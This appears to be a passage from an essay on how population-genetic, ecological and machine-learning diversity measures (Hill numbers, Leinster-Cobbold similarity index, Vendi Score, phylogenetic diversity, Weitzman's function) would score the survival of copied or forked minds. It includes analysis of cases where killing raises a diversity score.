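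Founder genome equivalents do much better than heterozygosity in the sample case, where they fall from a million to 1,000. Both measures depend on mean kinship, *m*, which rises from 0.0000005 to 0.0005. Founder genome equivalents are inversely proportional to *m*, so they reflect this thousandfold increase, but gene diversity, the pedigree version of heterozygosity, is 1 − *m* and barely changes. However, Lacy (1995), in *Clarification of genetic terms and their use*, stresses that founder genome equivalents are relative to a source population, and Lindgren notes that the method treats every gene in that population as unique. The calculation therefore counts the million people as wholly distinct, and it would give the same result if they were nearly identical.

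### Genets and ramets

Plants that clone themselves are a natural example of the copying case. A whole grove may have grown from a single seed. Botanists call each stem or shoot a ramet, and all the ramets that descend from one fertilized egg a genet. The difference matters for conservation because a stand with many stems could be little more than one plant. *Clonality disguises the vulnerability of a threatened arid zone Acacia* reports that almost all the variation within a stand of trees consisted of very minor variants of one dominant genotype.

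Mutations make clones harder to count, because old clones accumulate small differences. *Influence of fruit dispersal on genotypic diversity and migration rates*, a study of a desert cactus, describes two possible mistakes. A biologist may take similar plants for one clone when they grew from different seeds, or take a mutated clone for a new plant. The usual solution is to measure the genetic distance between every pair of ramets and plot how often each distance occurs. Pairs from the same clone typically form a peak near zero, and pairs from different seeds form another peak further out. Biologists set the threshold for counting two ramets as the same clone in the valley between the peaks.

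*Genet assignment and population structure analysis in a clonal forest-floor herb* applied this method to 372 ramets of *Cardamine leucantha*. The distances ranged from 0 to 155, with two clear peaks. A threshold of 43 gave 61 genets, whereas two other programs gave 67 and 68. *Long‐term demography and spatial genetic structure*, a study of sassafras trees, tried a range of thresholds and calibrated the choice against stems that fieldwork had shown to be connected. It also reported the ratio of genets to ramets, which is near 1 if almost every stem is a separate plant and near 0 if almost all are clones. For the herb, this ratio is 61/372, or 0.16.

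The next table compares a count of genets with the two pedigree measures. Each figure is the change from a starting population of a million unrelated people.

| Case | Gene diversity (1 − *m*) | Founder genome equivalents | Genets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | −12.5% | −99.9996% | none |
| Sample | −0.05% | −99.9% | −99.9% |
| Scrambled copies | −50% | −99.9999% | −99.9999%, if the threshold exceeds the noise |

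Counting genets gives the most sensible answers here. It does badly in the majority case if each of the two types is a genet, because the count would still be two after 800,000 deaths.

The threshold is also harder to justify for minds. Botanists use it to work out whether two stems came from the same egg, which is a historical fact. A mutated clone never becomes a new genet, however old it gets, and *Implications of Extreme Life Span in Clonal Organisms*, which concerns seagrass clones thousands of years old, groups slightly different genotypes from one egg as a single lineage. Forks are usually already known to share an origin, and learning more about that origin can't settle how much separate life makes them different people.

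There might also be no valley to put the threshold in. The two peaks are separate because sexual reproduction produces large genetic differences in one step, while mutation produces small ones. Forks that keep having new experiences could differ by any amount in between. In the *Cardamine* study, a ramet joined a genet if it was close enough to at least one member. Under that rule, a chain of intermediate minds between two strangers, each only slightly different from the next, would put the strangers in the same genet.

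### Twins, learning and inheritance without sex

Genetic measures give wrong answers about people even without uploads. Identical twins come from one fertilized egg, so by the botanists' definition they are two ramets of one genet. Their kinship is 0.5, the same as each twin's kinship with themselves, and the pair counts as one founder genome. If one twin died, neither score would change.

Much of what distinguishes one twin from the other comes from experience, which kinship doesn't measure. The kinship of two forks would still be 0.5 after fifty years of separate life. People also learn from many others besides their parents, so two unrelated colleagues may think more alike than two brothers. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* extends effective population size to skills and customs that people learn from one another, and finds that definitions which usually agree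 can diverge in circumstances relevant to culture. It gives separate derivations for populations with single-parent inheritance in which the number of offspring varies or the population size changes between generations, and both would happen at once if one mind were copied a million times.

Finally, uploads would not reproduce sexually. Sex reshuffles genes in every generation, so when an animal dies, most of its alleles live on in others and can come together again in later generations. A dead person's memories and attachments are not spread among the survivors in this way, and reproduction would not reassemble them. If uploads neither aged nor reproduced, there would be no generations, so a rate of loss per generation would have no meaning. Copying could substitute for generations, with each mind passing on one version of itself instead of two sets of genes. The share of variation that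 *N* survivors keep would then be 1 − 1/*N*. One survivor would keep nothing, which is a better result than the 50% given by the formula for sexual reproduction, but fifty would still keep 98%.

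## What do diversity indices from ecology say about survivors?

Ecologists can compare the diversity of two reefs or forests without knowing how the organisms in them reproduce. They sort the organisms into species, record each species' share of the total (its relative abundance), and combine the shares into one number. The same arithmetic would work for uploads if each original person and all their copies counted together as one species.

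### Effective numbers

The oldest index is richness, the number of species, which ignores how common each species is. Leinster (2020), in *Entropy and diversity*, gives the example of the eight species of great apes. Because 99.99% of the individuals are human, there is effectively one species on a global scale.

Two other common indices use the relative abundances *p*ᵢ. The Simpson index, 1 − Σ*p*ᵢ², is the probability that two organisms drawn at random belong to different species. This is the formula for heterozygosity with species in place of alleles. Shannon entropy, −Σ*p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ, measures how uncertain an observer is about the species of the next organism. With logarithms to base 2, it is the smallest average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the species.

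Percentage changes in either index can be very misleading. Leinster and Cobbold, in *Measuring diversity* (2012), imagine an island with 10,000 equally common species. A meteorite wipes out 90% of the species and leaves the rest untouched. The Simpson index falls from 0.9999 to 0.999, a drop of less than 0.1%, because two randomly chosen organisms almost always belonged to different species before the impact and still do. Shannon entropy falls by only 25%.

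Jost (2006), also titled *Entropy and diversity*, compares this to confusing a sphere's radius with its volume. The radius is a good index of volume, but an engineer who used it as the volume would get dangerous results. A community of 16 equally common species is twice as diverse as a community of eight, yet its Shannon entropy is 4 bits compared with 3. Jost converts each index into an effective number, which is the number of equally common species that would give the same value. If the Simpson index is *x*, the effective number is 1/(1 − *x*), which equals 1/Σ*p*ᵢ². For Shannon entropy with natural logarithms, it is e raised to the power of the entropy. On the island, both effective numbers fall from 10,000 to 1,000.

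In 1973 the ecologist Mark Hill had already brought these numbers into one family:

*D* = (Σ*p*ᵢ^*q*)^(1/(1−*q*)).

The order *q* sets how much common types outweigh rare ones. Order 0 gives richness and order 2 gives the Simpson version. The formula is undefined at *q* = 1, but it approaches the Shannon version as *q* approaches 1. As *q* grows without limit, *D* approaches 1 divided by the share of the most common type.

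Whether diversity rose or fell can depend on the order of the Hill number used to measure it. Surveys of a coral reef in the western Caribbean found three fewer species in 2005 than in 1996, but the remaining species were more evenly balanced. The reef's Hill numbers fell at orders below about 0.3 and rose at higher orders.

### Copying one person

In the copying case, one person accounts for half of the two million minds, and each of the other 999,999 people accounts for one two-millionth. At order 1, the effective number is

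exp(½ ln 2 + ½ ln 2,000,000) = √(2 × 2,000,000) = 2,000.

At order 2, the other people's squared shares are negligible, so the sum Σ*p*ᵢ² is almost exactly ¼ and the effective number is 4. The founder genome equivalents for the same case are also 4, because the two formulas agree when nobody is related.

| Order | Before copying | After copying | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | none |
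| 1 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | −99.8% |
| 2 | 1,000,000 | 4 | −99.9996% |
| Limit as *q* grows | 1,000,000 | 2 | −99.9998% |

Nobody has died, but the score falls as it would in a catastrophe at every order in the table except 0. For comparison, the sample case, in which 999,000 people die, lowers the score by 99.9% at every order. Much less copying also lowers the score sharply at the higher orders. If someone makes only 1,000 copies of one person, the score falls by 0.6% at order 1, by half at order 2 and by 99.9% at the limit.

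The fall makes sense in ecology, because a forest that one species has overrun is less varied than before, even if a few specimens of every other species survive. But a measure of survival has to record who is still there, and relative abundance describes what a visitor would typically meet. Copying alone does not lower a Hill number. If someone copied all million people equally often, their shares would stay the same and so would the score.

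Order 0 avoids the problem because it counts the people who have at least one living instance. Like the botanists' count of genets, it requires a sharp rule for who belongs to which type. If any detectable difference makes a new type, the scrambled-copies case scores one million. The higher orders need the same rule, and they are also flawed because the killing in the majority case raises them.

### Adding similarity

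Leinster and Cobbold developed an index for ecologists who don't want to treat six species of barnacle as equal to six wildly different animals. It needs a similarity *Z*ᵢⱼ between 0 and 1 for every pair of types. The first step is to calculate how ordinary each type is:

(*Zp*)ᵢ = Σⱼ *Z*ᵢⱼ*p*ⱼ.

The ordinariness of type *i* is the average similarity between a member of that type and a random member of the population. A type is ordinary if it is common or resembles common types.

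The next step is to average ordinariness over the whole population and take the reciprocal. A plain average gives the index of order 2, which is therefore 1 divided by the average similarity of two random members. For other orders, one raises each ordinariness to the power *q* − 1, takes the average and then undoes the power. The general formula is

*D* = (Σ*p*ᵢ(*Zp*)ᵢ^(*q*−1))^(1/(1−*q*)).

If different types have nothing in common, (*Zp*)ᵢ is just *p*ᵢ and the formula reduces to Hill's.

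The main gain is that trivial distinctions have little effect. Leinster and Cobbold consider a community of three species with shares of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and suppose that a taxonomist splits the largest into two equal species. At the limit of high *q*, the Hill number doubles from 1.67 to 3.33, although the animals are the same. If the two new species have a similarity of 0.9, the new index rises only to 1.75. Likewise, a million scrambled copies with a pairwise similarity of 0.99 score 1.01, barely more than one person. That result depends on someone having recognized the differences as noise, because the similarity numbers are inputs to the formula.

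### The ceiling

The index has a serious weakness when everyone is slightly alike. Suppose that *N* people are equally common and that every two of them have the same similarity *s*. A random member of the population is the same person with probability 1/*N* and someone else otherwise, so everyone's ordinariness is

1/*N* + *s*(*N* − 1)/*N* = *s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*.

Since this is the same for all, every kind of average gives the same result, and at every order

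*D* = 1/(*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*).

As *N* grows, the second term approaches zero and *D* approaches 1/*s*. With *s* = 0.01, no population of this kind can score more than 100, whether it has a million members or eight billion, and the 1,000 survivors in the sample case score 91.

Real similarities would vary from pair to pair, but that variation removes the ceiling only at low orders. At order 2 the score is 1 divided by the average similarity, so an average of 0.01 between different people keeps it below 100 however the similarities are distributed. The score never increases with the order, so it also stays below 100 at higher orders.

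The loss from a massacre depends mainly on how many people survive. For a large starting population, the fraction of the score lost is roughly 1/(1 + *ns*), where *n* is the number of survivors. With *s* = 0.01 and 1,000 survivors, the loss is about 9%, even if eight billion people died. The score falls by half only when about 99 people are left.

Copying lowers the score far more. With the same similarity, the million people of the copying case start at almost 100. Adding a million copies of one of them lowers the score to 51 at order 0, 14 at order 1, 3.9 at order 2 and 2.0 at the limit. Copying now affects order 0 because each person contributes their share of the population divided by their ordinariness. The other 999,999 people are about as ordinary as before, at roughly 0.01, but their combined share has halved, so together they contribute 50 instead of almost 100. The copied person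 and the copies make up the other half and together contribute only about 1. An optimizer with this index as its target would choose to kill 999,000 people rather than let one person make a million copies.

### A number that nobody has measured

Everything therefore turns on *s*. The table shows the sample case at every order for a range of values.

| Similarity of two strangers | Ceiling | Score of a million people | Score of 1,000 survivors | Change |
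|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | −99.9% |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 999 | −99.8% |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 9,901 | 909 | −91% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 99.99 | 90.99 | −9% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.000 | 1.998 | −0.1% |

With *s* = 0, the index is again the headcount, as long as nobody makes copies. For all of humanity, the index stays close to the headcount only if the average similarity is far below one in eight billion. Nobody has measured how similar two human minds are, and it isn't clear how to do so.

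Leinster and Cobbold accept that there is no canonical way to choose similarities, and in their own example the choice changes which community is more diverse. They compare butterflies in the canopy of an Ecuadorian rainforest with those in the understorey. If different species count as having nothing in common, the canopy is more diverse at order 2, with an effective number of 3.7 against 3.2. If species of the same genus have a similarity of 0.5, a value they chose arbitrarily, the understorey is more diverse, with 2.8 against 2.4, because most of the canopy's butterflies belong to a single genus.

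The diversity score also depends on which characteristics are compared. Two strains of the malaria parasite look nearly identical when biologists compare their whole genomes, but quite different when they compare only the genes that the immune system responds to. If comparing whole genomes gave any two human strangers a similarity of 0.999, all of humanity would have a diversity score of 1.001.

Leinster and Cobbold regard this flexibility as an advantage, because a community can be diverse in one respect and uniform in another. An ecologist can publish both results, but anyone setting a survival target has to choose one, and small decisions can change the score greatly. For example, a distance *d* is commonly converted into a similarity with *Z* = e^(−*ud*), where the user picks *u*. If strangers are at distance 1, setting *u* to 4.6 gives them a similarity of 0.01, and the deaths in the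 sample case lower the score by 9%. Doubling *u* reduces the similarity to 0.0001, and the same deaths lower the score by 91%.

Another conversion sets similarity to 0 beyond a chosen distance, much like the capped weights proposed in the discussion of Wei Dai's post. If all strangers lie beyond the cutoff, the ceiling disappears and only close forks lose weight. This conversion is the more promising one for counting survivors, though someone still has to choose the cutoff.

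### The Vendi Score

Machine learning researchers have a related measure, which they use to check whether a collection of images, texts or molecules is varied. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, start from a square table of the similarities between all *n* items and divide every entry by *n*. They then calculate the table's eigenvalues, which show how much of the collection lies along each independent line of variation. For a suitable similarity function, the eigenvalues are never negative and add up to 1, so they can take the place of relative abundances. If they are *λ*₁, *λ*₂ and so on, the score is

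exp(−Σ*λ*ᵢ ln *λ*ᵢ).

This is Hill's formula at order 1. Pasarkar and Dieng (2023), in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, extend it to the other orders and prove that it gives the Hill numbers when different types have nothing in common. The score therefore collapses in the same way in the copying case, to 2,000 at order 1 and 4 at order 2. Pasarkar and Dieng recommend the limit of high *q* for detecting duplicates and orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity. A low score at the limit is a good warning that an image generator keeps repeating itself, but it is not evidence that anything has been lost.

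The Vendi Score does better than Leinster and Cobbold's index when everyone is slightly alike. If all pairs have similarity *s*, one eigenvalue, equal to *s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*, represents what everyone has in common. The other *N* − 1 eigenvalues each equal (1 − *s*)/*N* and represent how people differ. At order 1 these small eigenvalues dominate the score, which grows roughly in proportion to *N*^(1−*s*), without a ceiling. The figures below are for *s* = 0.01.

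| Order of the Vendi Score | A million people | 1,000 survivors | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 921,000 | 984 | −99.9% |
| 2 | 9,901 | 909 | −91% |
| Limit as *q* grows | 99.99 | 90.99 | −9% |

At order 1 the loss is almost the same as in a headcount. At order 2 the ceiling is 1/*s*², and at the limit it returns to the earlier 1/*s*. So two measures based on the same similarities can differ by a factor of more than 9,000 for the same million people.

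Even at order 1, the way people are described can still cap the score. Researchers usually get their similarities from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to items so that similar items have similar lists. If each list has 384 numbers and similarity is the inner product of two lists, at most 384 eigenvalues can be nonzero. No population could then score more than 384, and 1,000 random survivors might score nearly as high as the whole population. Similarity functions such as the Gaussian kernel, which falls off with the distance between two lists, avoid this limit.

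### How the Vendi Score behaves in practice

Some evidence suggests that the Vendi Score tracks human judgments of diversity. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), human annotators judged the diversity of sets of research proposals written by language models. The Vendi Score matched the majority judgment 87% of the time, more often than the other automatic measures.

Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, ran a broader test of 21 measures. They built sequences of datasets with 10,000 items each, changing only the number of categories, how evenly the items were spread over them, or how far apart the categories were. A good measure should rank the datasets in each sequence correctly. On simulated data, the Vendi Score of order 1 was one of six measures that did so almost perfectly. On sentences from Wikipedia, its average rank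 correlation with the correct order fell to 0.77, where 1 is perfect. The best measure, Graph Entropy, reached 0.88, and no measure met the standard that those six had met on simulated data.

Su and colleagues also found that results for individual measures could change with the embedding model, even among models meant to capture meaning. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) found more stable results, with the same method of generating ideas getting the highest Vendi Score under all five embedding models. But identifying the top method is easier than measuring the size of a loss, and Su and colleagues also tested only the order of the datasets. A measure could therefore pass both tests and still drop by only 1% when nearly everyone dies.

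The number of items also matters. Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov (2026), in *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models*, prove that the expected logarithm of the Vendi Score rises with the size of a random sample, so random deaths should not be expected to raise it. This is a useful property in a measure of survivors. In their tests on three sets of photographs, with a Gaussian kernel, the score was still rising at 20,000 images, which is about the largest collection for which they consider an exact calculation feasible. Anyone who wanted the score of a million minds would therefore have to approximate it, and a small sample would give too low a score.

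Under the axioms in *Measuring Diversity* (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2024), a diversity measure must change smoothly, rise when items move further apart, and rise whenever a duplicate is replaced with something new. The Vendi Score fails the last two. In one example with three points on a circle, moving one point away from the other two lowers the score from 1.941 to 1.916. However, two of the points are more than a quarter-circle apart, where the similarity used is negative and so falls outside the usual scale from 0 to 1.

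Leinster and Cobbold's index passes the test of distance but fails the test of duplicates, even when the similarities stay within the scale. Suppose there are three people. The second has a similarity of 0.45 to the first and 0.92 to the third, while the first and third have a similarity of only 0.07. Replacing the second person with a copy of the third raises the order 2 score from 1.53 to 1.70, because the copy has less in common with the first person than the second person did. Mironov and Prokhorenkova construct two measures that satisfy all three axioms, but both are NP-hard to compute, which in practice rules them out for large populations. The axioms also compare only collections of equal size, so they don't guarantee how even these two measures will change when somebody dies and isn't replaced.

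## Can the score rise when people are killed?

The score can rise when people are killed, and with ecology's indices this happens easily. *Decomposing diversity into measures of evenness, similarity, and richness* summarizes the nine requirements that Leinster and Cobbold set for a diversity index. They cover, for example, how the score changes when types become more alike or when someone adds a species with no members. None of them prevents the score from rising when a member of the population dies. Ecologists had little reason to want such a rule, since a meadow does become more varied when a weed that has overrun it dies back.

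### Killing towards balance

In the majority case, a killer murders 800,000 members of the larger of two groups. The table shows the Hill numbers as the killing goes on, assuming that members of the same group are identical and that the two groups are completely distinct.

| Killed so far | Larger group | Smaller group | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 | Limit as *q* grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
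| 0 | 900,000 | 100,000 | 2 | 1.38 | 1.22 | 1.11 |
| 400,000 | 500,000 | 100,000 | 2 | 1.57 | 1.38 | 1.20 |
| 700,000 | 200,000 | 100,000 | 2 | 1.89 | 1.80 | 1.50 |
| 800,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

At order 2, the score rises by 64% while 80% of the people die, because Hill numbers above order 0 depend on how evenly people are spread across types as well as on the number of types. In a large population, at any finite order above 0, a death raises the score whenever the victim's type has a share greater than 1/*D*, where *D* is the current score. At the start, 1/*D* is 0.82 at order 2 and the larger group's share is 0.9. That share stays above 1/*D* until the groups are equal, so each killing raises the score.

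Under Leinster and Cobbold's index at order 2, a death similarly raises the score if the victim is more ordinary than the average member by more than a certain margin, which shrinks towards zero as the population grows. Unless everyone is equally ordinary, some members of any population must be more ordinary than average, so an optimizer with this target will nearly always find somebody whose death would raise the score.

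Leinster's *Entropy and diversity* lists about 7.47 billion humans and 407,500 chimpanzees, the next most common great ape species. Using its figures for all the great apes, the order 2 score is 1.0002. If all but 407,500 humans died and the other apes were unharmed, the score would rise to 3.5.

Something like the majority case also occurs in nature. *Disproportionate declines of formerly abundant species underlie insect loss* describes a decline that was largest among common insects, which by itself makes the remaining community more even. The study tracks total abundance and the number of species alongside the order 2 effective number, so a rise in evenness could not hide the loss of insects. An optimizer that targets a single score has no other measures to reveal such a loss.

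### One best distribution for every order

The orders often disagree about which of two populations is more diverse, but a killing that raises the score at one order need not lower it at another. This follows from a theorem about the highest possible score, which Leinster (2009) first proved in *A maximum entropy theorem with applications to the measurement of biodiversity* and Leinster and Meckes (2015) proved more simply in *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond*. For a fixed list of types and fixed similarities between them, at least one way of dividing the population among the types gives the highest possible score at every order, and that score is the same at every order. The theorem requires only that similarity is symmetric, so that a frog is as similar to a newt as the newt is to the frog.

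The proof uses distributions in which every type present is equally ordinary. Such a distribution has the same score at every order. Leinster and Meckes take a very low order and show that some distribution with the highest score at that order must be of this kind, because otherwise moving a little of the population from the most ordinary type to the least ordinary one would raise the score. As the order rises, this distribution's score stays the same and no other distribution's score can increase, so it also has the highest score at every higher order. Leinster and Meckes then let the low order shrink towards zero to extend the result to all orders.

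Leinster and Meckes illustrate the result with a pond that has two species of frog and one of newt. The frogs have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.4 to the newt. The best distribution is 26.1% for each frog species and 47.8% for the newt. If the pond starts with 1,000 animals of each species, killing about 455 of each frog species produces the best distribution and raises the order 2 score from 1.41 to 1.46.

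Finding the best distribution is NP-hard in general, but this offers little protection because an optimizer can raise the score one death at a time without knowing where the maximum lies.

### Types with a share of zero

In the pond, the best distribution includes every species, but for some other similarities, every best distribution leaves out at least one type. The simplest example in Leinster and Meckes has three types in a row. The middle type has a similarity of 1 to both of its neighbors, which have a similarity of 0 to each other. The only best distribution puts half of the population in each neighbor and none in the middle type.

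Leinster and Meckes admit that an ecologist may be shocked to hear that losing a species can raise diversity. They defend the claim with a forest that has one species of oak and ten of pine, all equally common. If an eleventh pine species arrives in equal numbers, pine dominates the forest even more, so it seems reasonable to say that diversity has fallen. By the same reasoning, removing the eleventh pine species makes the forest more diverse. The index describes only relative abundances, so when one species disappears, the shares of all the others grow, including the oak's. Leinster and Meckes also say that a fire that burns half of a well-mixed forest may be a disaster and still leave its diversity unchanged.

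This is a convincing account of what "diverse" means. The index doesn't measure the worth of the eleventh pine. But a measure of survival has to count the loss itself, and an index of relative abundance reflects only how the loss changes the proportions of what remains.

*The maximum entropy of a metric space* (2019) proves that any excluded type has a similarity of at least 1/*D* to some type that remains, where *D* is now the maximum diversity. If *D* is 100, a similarity of 0.01 is enough. The paper also offers the reassurance that a species drops out if it is so ordinary that others display all of its features more vividly, but the proof guarantees less than that.

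A person's death can raise the score even if they resemble everyone else only very weakly. Suppose 100 people have nothing in common with one another, and one more person, a generalist, has a similarity of 0.02 to each of them. In a population made up only of the other 100, the generalist's ordinariness would be 0.02, twice anyone else's, and the distribution that maximizes the score gives the generalist a share of zero. The order 2 score is 97.2 with all 101 alive and rises to 100 if the generalist dies.

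### How different must people be?

Leinster and Meckes reply to the worried ecologist that people who instinctively oppose eliminating species are assuming that the distinctions between species matter a great deal. Anyone who believes this should choose low similarities. They show that a similarity below 1/(*n* − 1) between every two of *n* types is enough to guarantee that exactly one distribution maximizes diversity and that it keeps every type.

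For eight billion people, each a separate type, the limit is

1/7,999,999,999 ≈ 0.000000000125.

All 32 billion billion pairs of people, including siblings, spouses and close colleagues, would have to stay below the threshold. With no copies, such a population would score more than four billion at every order, which is within a factor of two of a headcount. Resemblance would then count for almost nothing, which is why the condition protects everyone.

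This condition is sufficient but not necessary. Leinster and Meckes also prove that no type drops out if each type's similarities to all the others add up to less than 1. Two forks could then have a similarity of 0.9, provided that each fork's similarities to the rest of humanity added up to less than 0.1. Similarities taken from a taxonomic tree never make a type drop out, however high they are, as long as no two types are identical. However, a single upper limit on all pairs cannot be higher than 1/(*n* − 1). With 101 people, for example, the limit is 0.01, and if the generalist had a similarity of exactly 0.01 to each of the others, the generalist's best share would already be zero.

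The exact conditions are harder to check. Some best distribution keeps every type if and only if two things are true:

- There is a way to give every type a share above zero that makes them all equally ordinary.
- No shift of shares away from that arrangement lowers the average similarity of two random members.

If every such shift raises the average, the arrangement is the only best distribution. The similarity matrix must have a positive weighting and be positive semidefinite, or positive definite for the stricter version. The stricter version holds exactly when losing any type would lower the highest achievable score. *Magnitude and diversity of trees* (2026) studies the problem in spaces where similarity depends on distance, and calls a case in which every type has a place "rather exceptional".

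Even these conditions guarantee only that every type is present when the score is at its maximum. The majority case satisfies all of them, since the two groups have a similarity of 0, yet most of the larger group still dies. The same thing happens with the oak and the pines if any two pine species have a similarity of 0.9 and none has any similarity to the oak. These similarities form a tree, so the best distribution includes every species, but with only one tree of each pine species for every ten oaks. In a forest with 100 trees of each species, losing 990 of the 1,100 pines would raise the score at order 2 from 1.30 to the maximum of 2.1.

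### Multiplying by the population

If the problem is that the index depends only on population shares, an obvious fix is to multiply it by the number of people alive. In the majority case, the order 2 score would then fall from 1.22 million to 400,000, a loss of 67%. The fix also makes the score fall sharply after mass death when everyone is slightly alike. With a similarity of 0.01 between strangers, the deaths in the sample case lower the original index by only 9% but the product by 99.9%.

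Killing can still raise the product. At order 2, it does so when the victim is more than one and a half times as ordinary as the average member. Suppose that 500,000 people are of one type and another 500,000 each have a type of their own. The index is about 4 and the product about 4 million. If a killer leaves only one member of the large type alive, the index rises to 500,001 and the product to about 250 billion, although half of the population is dead.

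Giving the population more weight makes it harder for a death to raise the index, but doesn't rule it out. If the index is multiplied by the *k*th power of the population, a death raises it when the victim's ordinariness is more than (1 + *k*/2) times the average. In a population whose other members are all wholly distinct, a type that makes up a tenth of the total is about ten times as ordinary as the average, so *k* would have to be at least 18 to keep the death of one of its members from raising the index. Smaller types would need a still higher power.

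The product also brings back a problem with the headcount, which is that copying people raises the score. One extra copy of everybody leaves the shares unchanged and doubles the population, so it doubles the score. If the similarity between any two different people is 0.01, a million different people have a product of just under 100 million, which is slightly less than the score of a single survivor who runs as 100 million identical copies.

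### Using only order 0

The other fix is to ignore evenness by using only order 0. If different types have nothing in common, the score is then the number of surviving types, so no killing can raise it and an optimizer gains nothing from the murders in the majority case.

The score remains 2 after 800,000 deaths, and it would still be 2 if only one person in each group were left. The next death would then halve it. Order 0 avoids this pattern if every original person is a separate type.

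Once the measure accounts for similarity, killing people can raise the score even at order 0. A person who resembles many others makes all of them more ordinary, which lowers their contributions to the score. In the three-type example, equal numbers of each type score 4/3 at order 0, and the score rises to 2 when the middle type dies out. Copies have the same effect, so deleting the extra minds in the copying case also raises the score if strangers are slightly alike.

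| Event | Order 2 | Order 2 × population | Order 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority case | 1.22 → 2 | 1.22 million → 400,000 | 2 → 2 |
| Half a million people of one type, all but one killed | 4 → 500,001 | 4 million → 250 billion | 500,001 → 500,001 |
| Death of the generalist | 97.2 → 100 | 9,812 → 10,000 | 98.4 → 100 |
| One extra copy of everybody | no change | doubles | no change |

Killing the generalist still raises the score when the repairs are combined. Order 0 multiplied by the population is 9,936 while all 101 people are alive and 10,000 once the generalist is dead. The generalist adds one to the headcount and a third of a point to the order 0 score, but lowers the other hundred people's combined contribution to that score by almost two points.

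## Can forks be weighed by their family tree?

Killing can raise ecology's diversity indices because they average over a population, so each death changes the survivors' shares. A measure avoids this problem if it adds up what each member contributes beyond the others. The biologist Daniel Faith and the economist Martin Weitzman independently developed such measures in the early 1990s. Their scores never rise when a member is lost, and an exact copy adds nothing.

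### Adding up the branches

In *Conservation evaluation and phylogenetic diversity*, Faith (1992) wanted conservationists to protect as many different biological features as possible without having to list the features of every species. He used the evolutionary tree as a stand-in for those lists, since species that separated long ago have had more time to become different. The phylogenetic diversity (PD) of a group of species is the total length of the branches that connect them to the root of the tree.

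Suppose the root lies 60 million years in the past. One branch leads straight to a heron. The other runs for 58 million years and then splits into two finches, which have evolved separately for the last 2 million. The PD of the three birds is 60 + 58 + 2 + 2 = 122 million years. Losing one finch reduces the PD by only 2 million years, because the shared branch still leads to the other finch. Losing both reduces it by 62 million.

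*Phylogeny-based metrics of biodiversity* (Wicke and Mooers, 2026) describes PD as monotone, meaning no extinction can raise it, and submodular, meaning a species never adds more to a large group than to a smaller group within it. For example, a finch adds 60 million years of PD to a group containing only a heron, but only 2 million if the other finch is already there.

Conservationists use PD. The Zoological Society of London's EDGE of Existence program ranks threatened species partly by how much evolutionary history only they represent, and it has supported more than 120 projects.

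### Weitzman's recursion

Faith's measure needs a tree, but the diversity function that Weitzman (1992) proposed in *On Diversity* needs only a distance between every two members. A single member has a fixed value. For a larger group *S*,

*V*(*S*) = max over *i* of [*V*(*S* without *i*) + distance from *i* to the rest],

where the distance from *i* to the rest is the distance to *i*'s nearest neighbor in the group.

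Suppose one person is worth 10, and that Ana and Ben are 3 apart, Ben and Carla 4, and Ana and Carla 6. The three pairs are then worth 13, 14 and 16. For the whole group, one sets each person aside in turn:

- Without Ana: 14 + 3 = 17
- Without Ben: 16 + 3 = 19
- Without Carla: 13 + 4 = 17

The largest result is 19, so that is the group's diversity. If an exact copy of Ben joins as a fourth member, its distance to Ben is 0, so the diversity stays at 19. If Ben and his copy both die, the diversity falls to 16.

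No death can raise the score, because *V*(*S*) is always at least *V*(*S* without *i*) plus a distance that can't be negative. The generalist's death raised the repaired ecological indices, but if one person is worth 1 and distance is 1 minus similarity, it lowers this score from 100.98 to the 100 of the hundred others.

Weitzman's function also has no upper limit when everyone is slightly alike. With a similarity of 0.01 between strangers, a million people score 990,000 and 1,000 survivors score 990. The drawback is that small differences add up. A million scrambled copies at a distance of 0.01 from one another score about 10,000, compared with 1.01 on Leinster and Cobbold's index.

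The recursion is slow to compute because a direct calculation covers every possible subgroup, and thirty people can form more than a billion subgroups. It becomes easy if the distances come from a tree whose tips are all equally far from the root, because setting people aside in any order then gives the same total. If a single member is also worth the full distance from root to tip, that total is Faith's PD.

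Neither measure supplies the distances. In *What to preserve*, Weitzman calls the problem of preserving diversity ill-defined until someone specifies what diversity is worth. He applied his own function to crane conservation, mainly to illustrate how such an analysis could work.

### A fork as a branch

For minds, a branch can begin at a person's birth, grow by one year for every year they live, and split when they fork. If a 40-year-old forks and both instances live for another year, the tree contains 40 + 1 + 1 = 42 years of distinct life. One person who never forked would have 41, and two unrelated people would have 82. The fork therefore adds 1/41, or about 2%, of a person. After 40 years apart, the two instances have 120 years between them, compared with 80 for one person and 160 for two, so the fork then adds half a person.

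The branches begin at birth. If they ran back through parents and grandparents, strangers would share most of their history, and the result would resemble the genetic measures. Starting at birth also makes identical twins two separate people from the beginning.

But without forks, PD is the sum of everyone's ages. A newborn's death barely lowers it, and an optimizer with room for only 1,000 people would save the 1,000 oldest. A simple fix is to give everyone the same starting length on a fixed date, whatever their age. The calculations below use 40 years.

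Conservation biologists have two ways to credit individual species, and both are informative about forks. The fair proportion index divides each shared branch equally among its living descendants. In the example with 42 years, each fork gets 40/2 + 1 = 21. The other method, heightened evolutionary distinctiveness, asks how much a species can be expected to add given that its relatives may die out. If one fork has a probability *ε* of dying, the other's expected contribution is

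1 + 40*ε*.

With a 10% risk, this is 5 years instead of 1. An exact backup copy of a 40-year-old would have an expected contribution of 4 years, although it adds nothing to PD while the original lives. Expected contribution therefore reflects the reason for cloning Kuporovitch a second time, which the kinship figures left out.

### When forks merge

A merge joins two branches, so the family tree becomes a network. Biologists face the same problem with hybrid species and with genes that pass between unrelated microbes. They have proposed several versions of PD for networks, and the choice among them makes a large difference for minds.

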